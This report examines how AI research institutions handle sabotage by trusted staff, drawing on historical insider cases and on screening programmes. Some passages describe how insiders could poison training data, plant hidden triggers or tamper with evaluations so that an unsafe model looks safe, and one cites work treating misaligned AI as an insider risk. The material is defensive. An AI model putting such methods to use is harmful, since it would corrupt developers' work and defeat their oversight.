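# How AI research institutions respond to sabotage by trusted staff

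## What insider sabotage is and what an AI laboratory has to protect

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to an institution's work, data or systems by someone the institution trusts to use them. That person may be a current employee, intern or contractor, or a former one whose password still works. Locks and firewalls keep strangers out, but an insider has a valid badge and account, and much of what a saboteur does looks like ordinary work.

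Sabotage at an AI research institution can damage a training run that has used months of computing time, or a model that other people are about to rely on. Managers who suspect a staff member have to decide when to end that person's access, what to secure, and whether to call the police. Employers in other fields faced these decisions earlier, including companies whose system administrators left destructive code behind in the 1990s. AI companies have faced them publicly only since about 2024.

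### Insiders, and four acts that people confuse

An insider is a person with authorised access to an institution's systems, premises or materials. Some official definitions are broader. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers people who once had access and people who only know how the organisation works, which would include a retired engineer who remembers the network's layout. The narrower definition is more useful to an institution planning its response, because the institution can close accounts that were left open by mistake but can do little about what people remember.

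Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust in potentially harmful ways, rather than as anyone with access, so an honest employee is not an insider. They report that most known insiders turned against their organization after joining it, which limits what a background check at hiring can catch. They also concede that many personnel security practices have little empirical evidence behind them, which is a reason for some caution about the official guides.

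Sabotage is deliberately damaging or corrupting work, data or systems. Theft is taking something of value, which at an AI company is often a copy of a model. Espionage is covertly collecting secrets for a government or a competitor, and it often involves theft. Leaking is deliberately disclosing confidential information to people with no right to it, typically journalists. A thief, spy or leaker usually leaves the original in working order, so the company worries about who else has it. After sabotage, the company has to work out which of its own files it can still trust. One person can commit both theft and sabotage, for example by copying a model and then deleting the company's version.

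INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, from a US association of intelligence and security organisations, limits sabotage to destruction that the insider specifically intends as harm to the organisation or someone in it. CISA's definition is looser and includes deliberately ignoring maintenance procedures and contaminating clean rooms. The looser definition fits AI work better, because an insider can corrupt a dataset without destroying it in the ordinary sense, and a researcher who tampers with another team's experiment to free up chips may have no ill will toward anyone.

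The standard US government definition of insider threat covers much more than sabotage. President Obama set up the National Insider Threat Task Force in October 2011 to protect classified information from people already cleared to see it. In November 2012 his administration issued a policy that defines insider threat as the danger that an insider will use "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to the security of the United States. The policy, included in the task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), lists espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, and the loss or degradation of a department's resources. The Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" the same way. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) also use this definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* and stress that it does not require malicious intent.

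The word "unwittingly" makes the definition so broad. It can cover an engineer who mistypes a command and deletes a week of results, or one who opens a forged email and gives away a password, though neither is a saboteur. CISA separates careless staff, who know the rules and ignore them, from staff who make a mistake, and its revised guide of September 2026 still covers both, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

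The 2012 definition is limited to national security, so ruining a private company's training run falls outside it unless the country is also harmed. One definition of *insider threat* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes harm to an organisation's own operations and assets. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), a guide for organisations of any size, explicitly covers damage to a company's systems and equipment.

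A broad category is useful for prevention, because a backup protects against typing errors as well as sabotage, but it is poorly suited to response, because finding an "insider incident" does not establish that anybody did anything wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* raised a related complaint, that the 2012 policy allowed agencies to use counterintelligence staff against people suspected of leaking. The 2011 order exempts disclosures that whistleblower law protects, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) recommends training staff in the difference between lawful whistleblowing and leaking. These measures address the complaint only for people whose disclosures the law covers.

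### How engineers build a model, and where a saboteur could reach it

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights begin as random numbers. A training program then takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. In the simplest version, step $t$ of training is

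$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $g_t$ for the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest, and $\eta$ for a number that sets the size of the step. A big training run repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

Each new set of weights carries forward the effects of earlier training batches. If somebody corrupts the training examples on Monday and a colleague repairs them on Wednesday, Friday's weights may still contain the damage, and reading the weights will not reveal it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that security tools can flag a changed line in ordinary software, but poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished system. They reserve "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model worse at its work, and use "model subversion" for planting hidden behaviour, such as a trigger phrase that switches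 on harmful output. Both count as sabotage in this report because both deliberately corrupt the company's work.

Staff and outside contractors collect text, images and program code for training data, filter out rubbish and write example answers. Because the dataset is huge and constantly changing, many of them need permission to alter it. A saboteur could add bad examples, remove good ones or mislabel them. A small number of bad examples can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Making a model worse overall would presumably take more. Datasets that nobody has tampered with are also full of duplicates, broken characters and wrong labels, so whoever finds the bad examples will probably suspect a faulty filter first.

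**Code.** Research engineers change the training code every day, and many can launch runs with their own settings. A small alteration can leave the program running while the model learns badly. A ByteDance intern allegedly did this in 2024, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, cites the allegation as a sign of what even junior staff could do. Honest mistakes can look the same, because a wrong sign or a badly shuffled dataset often causes no crash, only a disappointing model some days later. Teams normally keep a history of who changed which line, which helps investigators, but it identifies only the account used, and somebody other than its owner may have made the change.

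Training runs on a cluster, a large group of chips with shared storage and a fast network between them. Infrastructure engineers have administrator rights over it, and so do the cloud provider's staff if the company rents its machines. Researchers mostly just submit jobs. Someone with administrator rights could stop other people's jobs, slow them down or damage files in the shared storage. This tampering can look like an ordinary fault, because chips overheat, cables fail and disks fill up, and with thousands of machines something is nearly always broken. Engineers restart the job and move on, which may erase the only signs of tampering.

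**Checkpoints.** The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume from that point. Engineers can undo most damage at the earlier stages by going back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began, provided they know when that was. A saboteur could delete or alter checkpoints. Engineers working on the training run, storage administrators and the clean-up software that removes old copies to save space can normally all access them, so a malicious deletion is hard to tell from a clean-up that removed too much.

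*AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats advice from RAND, a US research institute, to give fewer people access to sensitive systems. RAND was concerned with the theft of model weights. The relevant permission for sabotage is permission to change or delete, and a company could guard copying closely while letting everyone on the project delete. Two-person control, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive act, would also cover deletion, but it would slow work somewhat.

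**Evaluation.** Before release, and often during training, a team tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. A saboteur with access to the test questions, the scoring program or the stored results could make a good model look poor or an unsafe one look safe. Scores also change for innocent reasons, such as a reworded question or a scoring bug, so an odd result tends to prompt a rerun rather than an inquiry. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude degradation relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and standard tests of ability, but this detection fails if the same insider can reach both the model and the tests. The evaluation stage therefore deserves extra protection.

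**Deployment.** Product and operations engineers put the finished model on servers and surround it with standing instructions and filters. Deployment starts inside the company. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public sees them, and that this makes those systems targets for sabotage as well as theft. A saboteur could swap in altered weights or switch off a filter. Users and staff would notice if the model became worse or less careful, but a routine update can have the same effect.

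Banerjee and Aarne think deliberate degradation of models is unlikely at current levels of capability, because no urgent race between the United States and China yet gives an attacker reason to invest in it. That reasoning applies to states, but an aggrieved employee does not need a strategic motive. CISA's account of malicious insiders includes many who wanted to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. The TrojAI report also points out that an insider can poison training data or plant hidden triggers without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. An institution should therefore expect crude sabotage earlier than sophisticated sabotage, and should expect it to appear as an unexplained fault in someone's run.

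### The three parts of a response

Access revocation means ending every way a person can reach systems or premises. This is hard to do completely, because closing someone's email and cancelling their badge still leaves the digital keys on their laptop, the jobs they scheduled, and any service accounts they set up. Service accounts are used by software and may keep working after the person who created them has left. CISA added material on hostile departures to the 2026 revision of its insider threat guide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

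Custody is documented control over an item such as a laptop, log, credential or model. In a sabotage case, investigators need custody of the evidence so that it stays unaltered after the event and there is a record of who has held it, known as the chain of custody. The institution also needs custody of its surviving assets, above all the last good checkpoint, so that the suspect can't access them.

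Referral is the decision to hand a suspected offence to the police or another investigating authority. Under the National Insider Threat Task Force's 2024 guide, US agencies must have written procedures to ensure that an internal inquiry does not taint evidence or endanger a later prosecution. The task force also advises them to agree in advance with their lawyers, and with investigators who have legal powers, on when to hand over a case. Those rules bind agencies with access to classified information, and contractors who hold such information must run their own programmes. An AI company without classified work can decide these things for itself, or put off deciding until it has a suspect. It is hard to know how often companies choose not to report insider offences. The task force quoted estimates in 2016 that close to 75 per cent of insider thefts go unreported or undetected, but the figure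 covers only theft and does not separate the cases victims chose not to report from those they never detected.

An invented case shows how the three parts interfere with each other. A company is six weeks into a training run on 8,000 rented chips, and the error has jumped on four nights. An engineer notices that each jump followed a small change to the data settings, made from a service account that a colleague, Petra, set up last year. Petra missed a promotion in the spring. She may be sabotaging the run, but it is equally possible that an automated job has been misfiring since an update or that someone else has the account's key.

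If the company disables Petra's accounts that evening, she will know within minutes. She can then wipe her phone and home computer and warn anyone who helped her. If the security team overlooks the service account, the changes may continue while everyone believes the problem is solved. If she is innocent, the company will have wrongly accused her and alerted the real saboteur.

The company could instead leave everything running and record more activity, hoping to link the next change to a login from Petra's laptop. At two dollars per chip per hour, each day of monitoring uses $384,000 of computing time, and each new checkpoint contains the damage. The task force's 2024 guide tells agencies to keep the details of their monitoring from the information technology department, which has the most staff with powerful access. At an AI company, those staff may include Petra's friends or Petra herself.

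Suppose a manager loses patience, takes the laptop from Petra's desk, switches it on and looks through the folders. Opening and moving files can change their dates, and afterwards it may be impossible to tell Petra's traces from the manager's. Meanwhile, engineers trying to save the run go back to last week's checkpoint and overwrite the altered settings, which destroys the evidence. Calling the police that night might have prevented both mistakes, but the police might also have asked the company to leave the accounts open for a while, or found too little to act on. If the company waits two weeks to call, the police will get a laptop that several people have already searched.

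Preparation makes some of this easier. If the logs go automatically to a store that Petra can't edit, the company can copy them, save the settings and checkpoints, and pause the run on the pretext of maintenance. This lets the company stop the damage without naming a suspect, and gives the security team time to find every account and close them all at once. The idle chips still cost $384,000 a day, and by Friday morning the company may still not know whether the cause is a saboteur or a broken script.

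## System administrators and logic bombs, 1996 to 2009

System administrators create accounts, install software and make backups, which requires permission to change or delete almost anything on an organisation's computers. By the 1990s a dismissed administrator could therefore do far more damage than most other dismissed staff, and the obvious precaution was to close the person's accounts at the moment of dismissal or just before. A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage on a set date or when a condition is met. It can still run after its author's account is closed because it usually has the server's own permissions.

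### Omega Engineering, 1996

Tim Lloyd spent 11 years at Omega Engineering, a New Jersey manufacturer that supplied measuring instruments to the US Navy and NASA. He was its only system administrator, and he installed the network that kept the programs for the factory's machines on one central server. In May 1995 Omega moved him from a supervisor's job to a support job, which his manager later called a demotion.

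*United States v. Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001), an appeal court opinion, sets out the evidence from Lloyd's trial. A data recovery expert testified that Lloyd planted the code before 21 February 1996 and tested it that day and again in April and May. Lloyd's time cards showed that he had worked late on or shortly before those days. Prosecution witnesses said that in June he told staff to save their files to the central server and stop making their own backups. Late that month his manager, Jim Ferguson, decided to fire him and worried that nobody else could get into the network. Ferguson asked Lloyd to give three other people access, but Lloyd never did.

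Omega fired Lloyd on 10 July and quickly escorted him out. He lost access almost immediately, and his lawyers argued that he could not have done the damage because he had no direct access afterwards. According to Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000), the first worker to arrive on the morning of 31 July set off the code by logging in. The code deleted about 1,200 programs and then purged them so that specialists could not recover them. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* put the cost at more than $10 million in losses and $2 million in reprogramming, and reported that 80 layoffs followed.

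Omega discovered the sabotage only when the server would not start. Ferguson repeatedly asked Lloyd for backup tapes and went to his house to look for them, without success. On 23 August a Secret Service agent with a search warrant found two reformatted backup tapes at the house, along with a hard drive containing the same commands as the code on the server. Ferguson's requests had given Lloyd several weeks' notice that Omega was looking for the tapes.

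A jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage in May 2000 and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. The judge then ordered a new trial because a juror had seen, during deliberations, a television report about an unrelated virus. The appeal court reinstated the verdict in October 2001, and Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to repay more than $2 million.

Omega's loose control of administrator rights let the defence argue that someone else could have been responsible. One of the programmers Omega hired to recover the files agreed under cross-examination that at least seven employees had top-level access. A witness who had helped install the network said that anyone who logged on had it. The jury convicted anyway, but other employers should take the argument seriously.

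Omega cut Lloyd's access promptly, but it made no difference because, according to the expert's evidence, the code had been on the server for at least 20 weeks. Backups that Lloyd could not reach would have helped much more.

### UBS PaineWebber, 2002

Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, quit in February 2002 after repeated complaints about his salary and bonuses, according to PLANSPONSOR's *"Logic Bomb" Scheme Fizzles on Ex-UBS Worker* (2006). His logic bomb went off in March, and the machine failures revealed the attack. Finextra reported that he had planted it on about 1,000 of the company's 1,500 networked computers in branch offices, while InformationWeek's *Ex-UBS Systems Admin Sentenced to 97 Months in Jail* reported that it knocked out up to 2,000 servers.

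Duronio also tried to profit from the sabotage. In the month before the code ran, he spent more than $21,000 on put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. The price held up and he lost the money. Prosecutors put the damage at more than $3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002). The Associated Press' *Former Sys Admin Gets 8 Years for Computer Sabotage* (2006) reported that in December 2006 a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the maximum under the sentencing guidelines, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution.

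It is unclear when UBS closed his accounts. Finextra reports that he built the code while he still worked there, but PLANSPONSOR, relaying a Reuters report, says he planted it after he quit, which would mean he could still get in. Either way, a rule about dismissal would have helped little. An employer can close someone's accounts before telling him he is fired, but an employee who resigns knows first and can prepare for as long as he likes. When an administrator resigns, the employer therefore needs to check the machines for anything he has left on them, as well as close his accounts.

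### The 2005 study and the rule on access

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied such cases together. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, which they found by searching news and court databases and the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. They included incidents that hit an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, such as banking or telecommunications, and in which the insider's main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. They worked backward from the damage, using investigative reports, court records and interviews.

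The unnamed defence manufacturer in one of their opening examples, which lost more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people, looks very much like Omega.

Former employees and contractors made up 59 per cent of the insiders. Of those who had left, 48 per cent had been fired and 38 per cent had resigned. Technical staff made up 86 per cent of all insiders, and system administrators were the largest group among them. A grievance preceded the attack in 85 per cent of cases, and 80 per cent of the insiders had already drawn attention through worrying or inappropriate behaviour.

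Only 43 per cent of the insiders had authorised access when they attacked. In 26 per cent of cases, the insider had left but the employer had never disabled their access. In another 31 per cent, the employer had disabled it but the insider got in anyway. Employers therefore closed accounts incompletely at least as often as they closed them late or not at all.

One employer in the study fired a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot to close his remote connection through the firewall. It also did not change the password for the root account, which has full control of a machine and may be shared by several administrators. He got back in after business hours and disabled the system for three days. Other insiders used a colleague's password or an extra account they had secretly created while still employed. In 65 per cent of the 26 cases with information on shared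 passwords, the employer had not changed them when the person left. Dawn Cappelli of CERT, who co-wrote the study, told PropertyCasualty360 (2005) that some organisations neglected to disable access at all, while others took the right steps but overlooked a single gap.

The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* recommends that employers deactivate accounts, authorisations and remote access immediately when someone's employment or contract ends, whatever the reason. It also recommends that they change every shared password the person knew, and audit accounts just before and just after the departure to catch any that nobody recognises. These steps should apply to contractors and temporary staff as well as permanent employees.

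Employers were already cutting off dismissed staff's access before the study. Omega had done a version of this in 1996, and so had the employers whose former staff got back in through a route the employer had missed. The study added evidence that employers have to close every route into the system, and that they need a list of those routes before the day of dismissal.

The study recommended other measures against logic bombs. An organisation should keep a trusted record of the files on each machine, store it somewhere safe and regularly compare the machine with it to detect unexpected code. Two people should approve important changes. Backups should be protected from the administrators who make them, since some insiders in the study had deleted or stolen backups. The study warned that comparing files works only with strict follow-through, because a person has to decide whether each change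 is legitimate.

### Why the warning signs cannot pick out a saboteur

Managers can't use the figures on grievances and bad behaviour to spot a future saboteur like Lloyd, mainly because of how the cases entered the study.

A case could enter the study only if somebody noticed the damage, recognised it as deliberate and traced it to an insider, and if the case then reached a newspaper, a court or the Secret Service. Ninety per cent of the insiders in the study faced criminal charges, but that figure reflects where the cases came from more than how often saboteurs get caught. Sabotage that passed for a hardware fault would not appear in the study. Keeney and colleagues acknowledged that their cases might not be representative and that organisations are often reluctant to report insiders.

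The selection rule also affected the findings on motive. The study included insiders who set out to do harm and excluded those who mainly wanted money or information. People who set out to harm an employer usually have a grievance against it, so the study was likely to find a high rate of grievances. Duronio might have been excluded because he bet on a fall in the share price.

More seriously, the study has no comparison group. It gives the share of saboteurs who showed warning signs, but a manager needs the share of people with warning signs who go on to commit sabotage. Calculating that requires knowing how many harmless employees show the same signs, which the study did not measure. The signs included lateness, arguments with coworkers and poor performance, which are not rare.

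Take an invented company with 10,000 staff, one of whom will commit sabotage. Suppose that 80 per cent of saboteurs show a warning sign, as in the study, and that 10 per cent of everyone else does too. Writing $S$ for "will commit sabotage" and $W$ for "shows a warning sign", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(S \mid W) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0008$$

or about 1 in 1,250. The company would have roughly 1,000 people under suspicion and a one-in-five chance that the saboteur was not among them. If 80 per cent of harmless staff also showed a sign at some point, the sign would carry no information at all. The 10 per cent and the one saboteur are guesses, but sabotage is rare enough that any plausible numbers lead to much the same place.

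Memory is a further source of bias, because colleagues who know that a man has wrecked the company are likely to remember his temper. At Lloyd's trial, government witnesses described shoving and verbal abuse, while nine former employees said they had never had a problem with him. He had scored 7 out of 10 on his last performance review. Ferguson had given him a glowing reference for another job, but said at trial that it was nothing but lies.

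The findings on access depend less on a comparison group because they describe how particular people got in. If a former employee used an account that the employer had left open, closing it would have blocked that route, even if many other former employees had open accounts and did no harm. The study's advice on closing access is therefore better supported than anything it implies about who is dangerous. Its advice to deal with grievances early may be good management, but the data cannot show that doing so prevents sabotage.

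### Fannie Mae, 2008

Three years after the study, the US mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed a contractor but left his access open for an afternoon. Rajendrasinh Makwana had worked there for about three years as an engineer with full administrator rights over its servers. Around 10 October 2008 he changed server settings without his supervisor's permission, which the FBI later treated as an honest error. Fannie Mae stopped him from sending scripts to its servers but let him keep writing them and keep his administrator rights. It ended his contract two weeks later.

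In *United States v. Makwana*, FBI agent Jessica Nye reconstructed the day from logs and interviews. She does not name the company in her affidavit, but Inman (2009) identified it.

| Time on 24 October 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 to 1:30 p.m. | A manager tells Makwana that this is his last day. He does not seem surprised. |
| 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | He learns that he must return his badge and laptop by the end of the day. |
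| 2:53 p.m. | Someone using his account and laptop gains full control of a development server, and that day's logs show the account creating and editing destructive scripts. |
| About 4:45 p.m. | He hands in the badge and laptop. |
| Late evening | The procurement department, which controls contractors' access, closes his account. |

Makwana logged in less than two hours after his dismissal, and his account stayed open for several more hours. The files were in a copy of the server from 25 October but not in one from 21 October. At Omega, by contrast, the code was in place months before the dismissal. Closing Makwana's account during the dismissal meeting would therefore probably have prevented the attack on Fannie Mae, unless he had another way in. The delay arose in the separate department that handled contractors, although the 2005 study had warned employers to treat contractors like permanent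 staff. The same weakness appeared in 2025 at Opexus, a US government contractor, where recently dismissed staff allegedly deleted databases.

Makwana hid the malicious code at the bottom of a legitimate script that ran every morning at 9:00. The code was set to check the date each day and do nothing until 31 January 2009. On that day it would have blocked the alerts that warn engineers of a fault, disabled logins and erased the logs that pointed to him. Then it would have overwritten the data on all 4,000 servers with zeros, removed the backup software and switched the machines off so that nobody could restart them remotely. Fannie Mae's engineers estimated that the attack would have cost millions of dollars and reduced or stopped operations for at least a week.

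A senior engineer found the code by chance on 29 October, when he scrolled past about a page of blank lines at the end of the legitimate script and saw more text underneath. Staff archived the script, locked down access to the servers, and preserved the servers and their logs. Over the next few days they checked all 4,000 machines twice for anything similar. They handled evidence much better than Omega had, though they had the advantage that nothing had been destroyed.

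A jury convicted Makwana in October 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010). Lloyd had received the same sentence, although his code had run and Makwana's had not.

### San Francisco, 2008

Terry Childs was the sole administrator of San Francisco's FiberWAN network, which more than 65 city departments used, so revoking his access could also have left the city without access to the network.

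The trouble began when a background check, which staff needed to pass to keep their access to law enforcement databases, turned up a felony conviction that Childs had not disclosed when he applied for the job. The city chose not to dismiss him at once, according to the law firm Fenwick & West's *Employee's criminal conviction affirmed for denying employer's access to its computer network*. Courthouse News' *Man Behind S.F. System Lockout Deemed Guilty* reports that Childs was also worried about layoffs, and that he took the network passwords and the backup copies of the network's configuration.

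On 9 July 2008 Childs had a surprise meeting with his boss, a police technology official and a human resources representative. Engineers listening by phone tested the passwords he gave, and none of them worked, according to Computerwoche's *Accused rogue admin Terry Childs makes his case*. Police arrested him on 12 July, and bail was $5 million. He later gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, at a secretly arranged meeting in jail, as CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* reported. Prosecutors then exposed a list of 137 usernames and group passwords for the city's remote connections by attaching it to a court filing that opposed his request for release.

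For 12 days, the city could not administer the network. It kept running, but a serious fault or an intrusion might have been very hard to fix. Whether this counts as sabotage is arguable, since Childs withheld control of the system but did not wreck it. A jury convicted him in 2010 under a California law against disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. He was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution. The jury also found damage of more than $200,000, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Childs* (2013). The court upheld the conviction and the restitution order, ABA Journal reported.

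The city called the police quickly, but Childs spent more than a week in jail before he gave up the passwords. At Omega, Ferguson asked Lloyd to share access, which also failed. He asked only after he had decided to fire Lloyd, and a request like that can warn an administrator of what is coming. When an administrator starts the job, nobody is under suspicion and the request is routine. That is the better time to give a second person working access and to store a tested copy of the passwords and configuration where the administrator cannot alter it. The second person can then do the same damage, so the employer also has to record what each of them does.

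## Screening and two-person control in laboratories and nuclear plants, 2001 to 2014

Companies that employed system administrators could prepare for the day one left, when the danger was known, but a laboratory that keeps anthrax has to keep checking whether people it hired 20 years ago can still be trusted with it. The US nuclear and chemical weapons programmes already did this through personnel reliability programmes, which combine vetting with continuing checks on everyone who has access. Most civilian biology laboratories had nothing comparable, and before 2001 the US rules on dangerous germs dealt mainly with shipping them.

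### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland had kept since the 1980s, so investigators had to consider American scientists as well as foreign terrorists.

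The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute until 1999. Its interest in him became widely known in August 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators ruled him out only after genetic tests had traced the spores to a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, in rooms he had never been able to enter.

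Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, had created the flask and looked after it. The Department of Justice argued that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why, and that the attacks revived a failing vaccine programme to which he had given his career. Investigators said they had excluded everyone else with access to the flask. When the government closed the case, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* stated that Ivins had acted alone. He died before anyone charged him, so this remains an allegation. The alleged crime was murder with the institute's germs rather than sabotage, but his managers faced the same decisions about access and evidence as they would in a sabotage case.

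The evidence was handled badly, because Ivins, the eventual suspect, was free to alter material that investigators would later rely on. The institute examined one of the anthrax letters while he worked there. In 2002 he gave the FBI samples from his own flask, and the Justice Department later called the samples questionable. He had also swabbed the building for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and told nobody. He might have done all of this even if he was innocent.

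The scientific evidence drew criticism too. The National Academies' *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The blog emptywheel, which is critical of the FBI, quotes a finding that the flask was not the immediate source and that someone would have had to grow a fresh batch from it. This does not contradict the Department of Justice, which had called the flask only the "parent material". The larger problem is that investigators used the flask to narrow their list of suspects. If the genetics do not single it out, the grounds for excluding people who never had access to it are weaker.

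### How Ivins lost his access

By the autumn of 2007 investigators were monitoring Ivins and trying not to alert him. They had put a tracking device on his car and, with the permission of the institute's commander, read his work e-mail. On 1 November they openly searched his home, cars and office. The Army barred him that day from the laboratories that handled the Ames strain, according to CBS News' *Army Suspended Anthrax Suspect Last March*. He could still work with Sterne, a milder strain used to vaccinate livestock.

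On 17 March 2008, Ivins spilled Sterne spores on his trousers, walked home to wash them, and reported the accident 80 minutes after it happened. The institute moved him to administrative duties and deactivated his badge for every laboratory area.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008) relayed a Washington Post report that Ivins kept his laboratory access until 10 July, much later than the March date from CBS News. The March date has better support, because CBS News relied on the Army's own accident report. The two dates may also refer to different kinds of access, since a co-worker saw Ivins in his office at the institute on 7 July.

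On 19 March, two days after the spill, his wife found him unconscious at home after an apparent suicide attempt. His lawyers later warned him to expect an indictment. On 9 July he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers, and the police took him to hospital the next day. The hospital released him on 24 July over a counsellor's objections. He took an overdose about two days later and died on 29 July, while prosecutors were preparing to ask a grand jury to indict him.

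The Army avoided warning Ivins by waiting for the open search, but this left a man whom the FBI suspected of five murders with access to the same strain. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether that was a reasonable risk. The March restriction removed much more of his access than the suspicion of murder had, and it was easier to justify because it rested on a small breach of the safety rules that anyone could verify.

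### What the institute could have known

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel, mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. The panel found a long history of mental illness, for which he would have lost his security clearance, according to *Panel*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News. Ivins had left this history off his annual medical forms. On other forms he had named a psychiatrist who treated him before the Army hired him, but no background investigator interviewed her. In his last months colleagues noticed signs of his decline, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report them.

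KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) relayed the panel's conclusion that the Army could have foreseen and prevented the attacks. That conclusion assumes Ivins was guilty, and the panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the case. The panel also had the benefit of hindsight, which makes any warning look clearer. But whether or not Ivins mailed the letters, the panel's findings about the forms show that the Army could have looked into his history and did not.

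In early 2002, a woman who had known Ivins as a young researcher told investigators that he was obsessive and unstable, and that they should worry about him because he worked with anthrax. But they eventually looked at more than 1,000 people, and Ivins kept his access to the Ames strain for over five more years.

### How a reliability programme works

A reliability programme begins with vetting. After the attacks, Congress required anyone with unescorted access to select agents (listed dangerous germs and toxins) to pass a Security Risk Assessment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) describes the process. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs and mental health, and the government searches federal databases for convictions and links to terrorism. The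 government repeats the assessment every five years, and by 2009 the FBI was also rechecking names about every six months. A full reliability programme adds some combination of interviews, medical record reviews, psychological and drug tests, credit checks and lie-detector tests.

Vetting mostly examines a person's past. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (National Research Council, 2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Staff in a reliability programme therefore have to report changes in their own lives, such as a new medicine, and worrying behaviour in colleagues. The biosecurity board wanted laboratories to teach staff that reporting colleagues was not "snitching", to name someone to whom a student could report a professor, and to guard against malicious reports.

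A person who is reported can be suspended without any finding of wrongdoing. According to an Army fact sheet quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?*, supervisors could suspend someone's entry privileges "until the situation is resolved" if the person seemed unusually distracted or under great stress. The board also wanted people to be able to withdraw from dangerous work without stigma.

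Suppose a virologist, Anna, has stopped sleeping since her brother died, and a colleague sees her leave a freezer unlocked. That afternoon her supervisor turns off her badge for the high-security rooms and gives her data to analyse at her usual salary. He explains why and tells her when he will review the decision. Someone also checks the freezer's contents, because a grieving employee could still have stolen from it. Three weeks later a doctor advises that she is fit to return, the inventory is in order, and the official in charge restores her access. If he refused, she would need a way to challenge the decision, and the US select agent rules allow appeals against decisions to limit or revoke access.

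Because suspension is temporary and carries no accusation, managers can use it on much weaker evidence than they would need for dismissal. In the invented company of the previous section, an employee with a warning sign had about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being the saboteur. If the sabotage would cost $10 million, and suspension were certain to prevent it, suspending that person would be worth at most

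$$0.0008 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$8{,}000$$

which might pay for a week or two away from sensitive systems, but not for the loss of a good engineer. Where the possible harm is an epidemic, the same reasoning justifies acting on fainter signs.

The threat of suspension can discourage honesty. If staff expect that admitting to depression will end their careers, they will leave it off the form, as Ivins did. To prevent this, suspensions have to be brief and routine in practice as well as on paper, and colleagues have to see some suspended people return with their careers intact. The Army's rules after Ivins's death did not make that easy. The 2008 regulation listed "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility" among the traits that could disqualify someone, and a fair number of successful scientists have such traits.

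### How much screening is worth its cost

The biosecurity board decided against requiring a full reliability programme at every laboratory that handled select agents. It found little evidence that psychological tests, credit checks or security clearances could identify a dangerous insider. Psychologists could often detect major mental illness, but detecting malicious intent seemed nearly impossible. Credit checks were hard to interpret because a graduate student's debts mean something different from a professor's, and there was no objective rule for judging reliability from either.

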